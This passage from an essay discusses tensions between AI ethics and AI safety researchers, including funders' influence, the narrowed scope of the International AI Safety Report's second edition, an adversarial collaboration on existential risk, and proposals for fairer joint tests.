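Some critics, Bender among them, don't regard the communities as natural allies, and bringing them together could do harm. Whoever pays for a joint project can shape its questions. Isto Huvila, who studied how people write archaeological reports, argued in 2011 that making a boundary object always involves some exercise of power. Someone has decided what belongs in the finished document, even though it looks neutral.

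The International AI Safety Report gives this worry some support. The first full edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the environment. The second concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and it dropped those sections but kept the one on loss of control. The narrower scope may be a division of labour, since other bodies study privacy and copyright. But an ethics researcher who had helped with the first edition could reasonably feel that the second left out her subject.

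The adversarial collaboration raises the same concern. Its main question was about existential catastrophe, and neither AI ethics researchers nor accelerationists had a group of their own. The funder recommended some participants on one side, and its staff were to judge several of the questions. Even so, the collaboration didn't produce the result the funder might have wanted. The concerned group moved five points towards the skeptics, who hardly moved.

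Refusing to cooperate also has drawbacks. The better-funded side will keep advising governments whether or not its critics take part, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh showed with their four modes of engagement that few papers bridge the fields as it is.

A joint test is also a smaller concession than a joint report, because participants don't have to endorse the other side's view of the world. It would be fairer if each side chose half the questions and half the judges, the money came from more than one source, and dissenters could publish their objections under their own names. The distraction argument would be a good subject. Before anyone collected the data, ethics and safety researchers could each write down what change in grants, legislative hearings or doctoral topics would show they were wrong.
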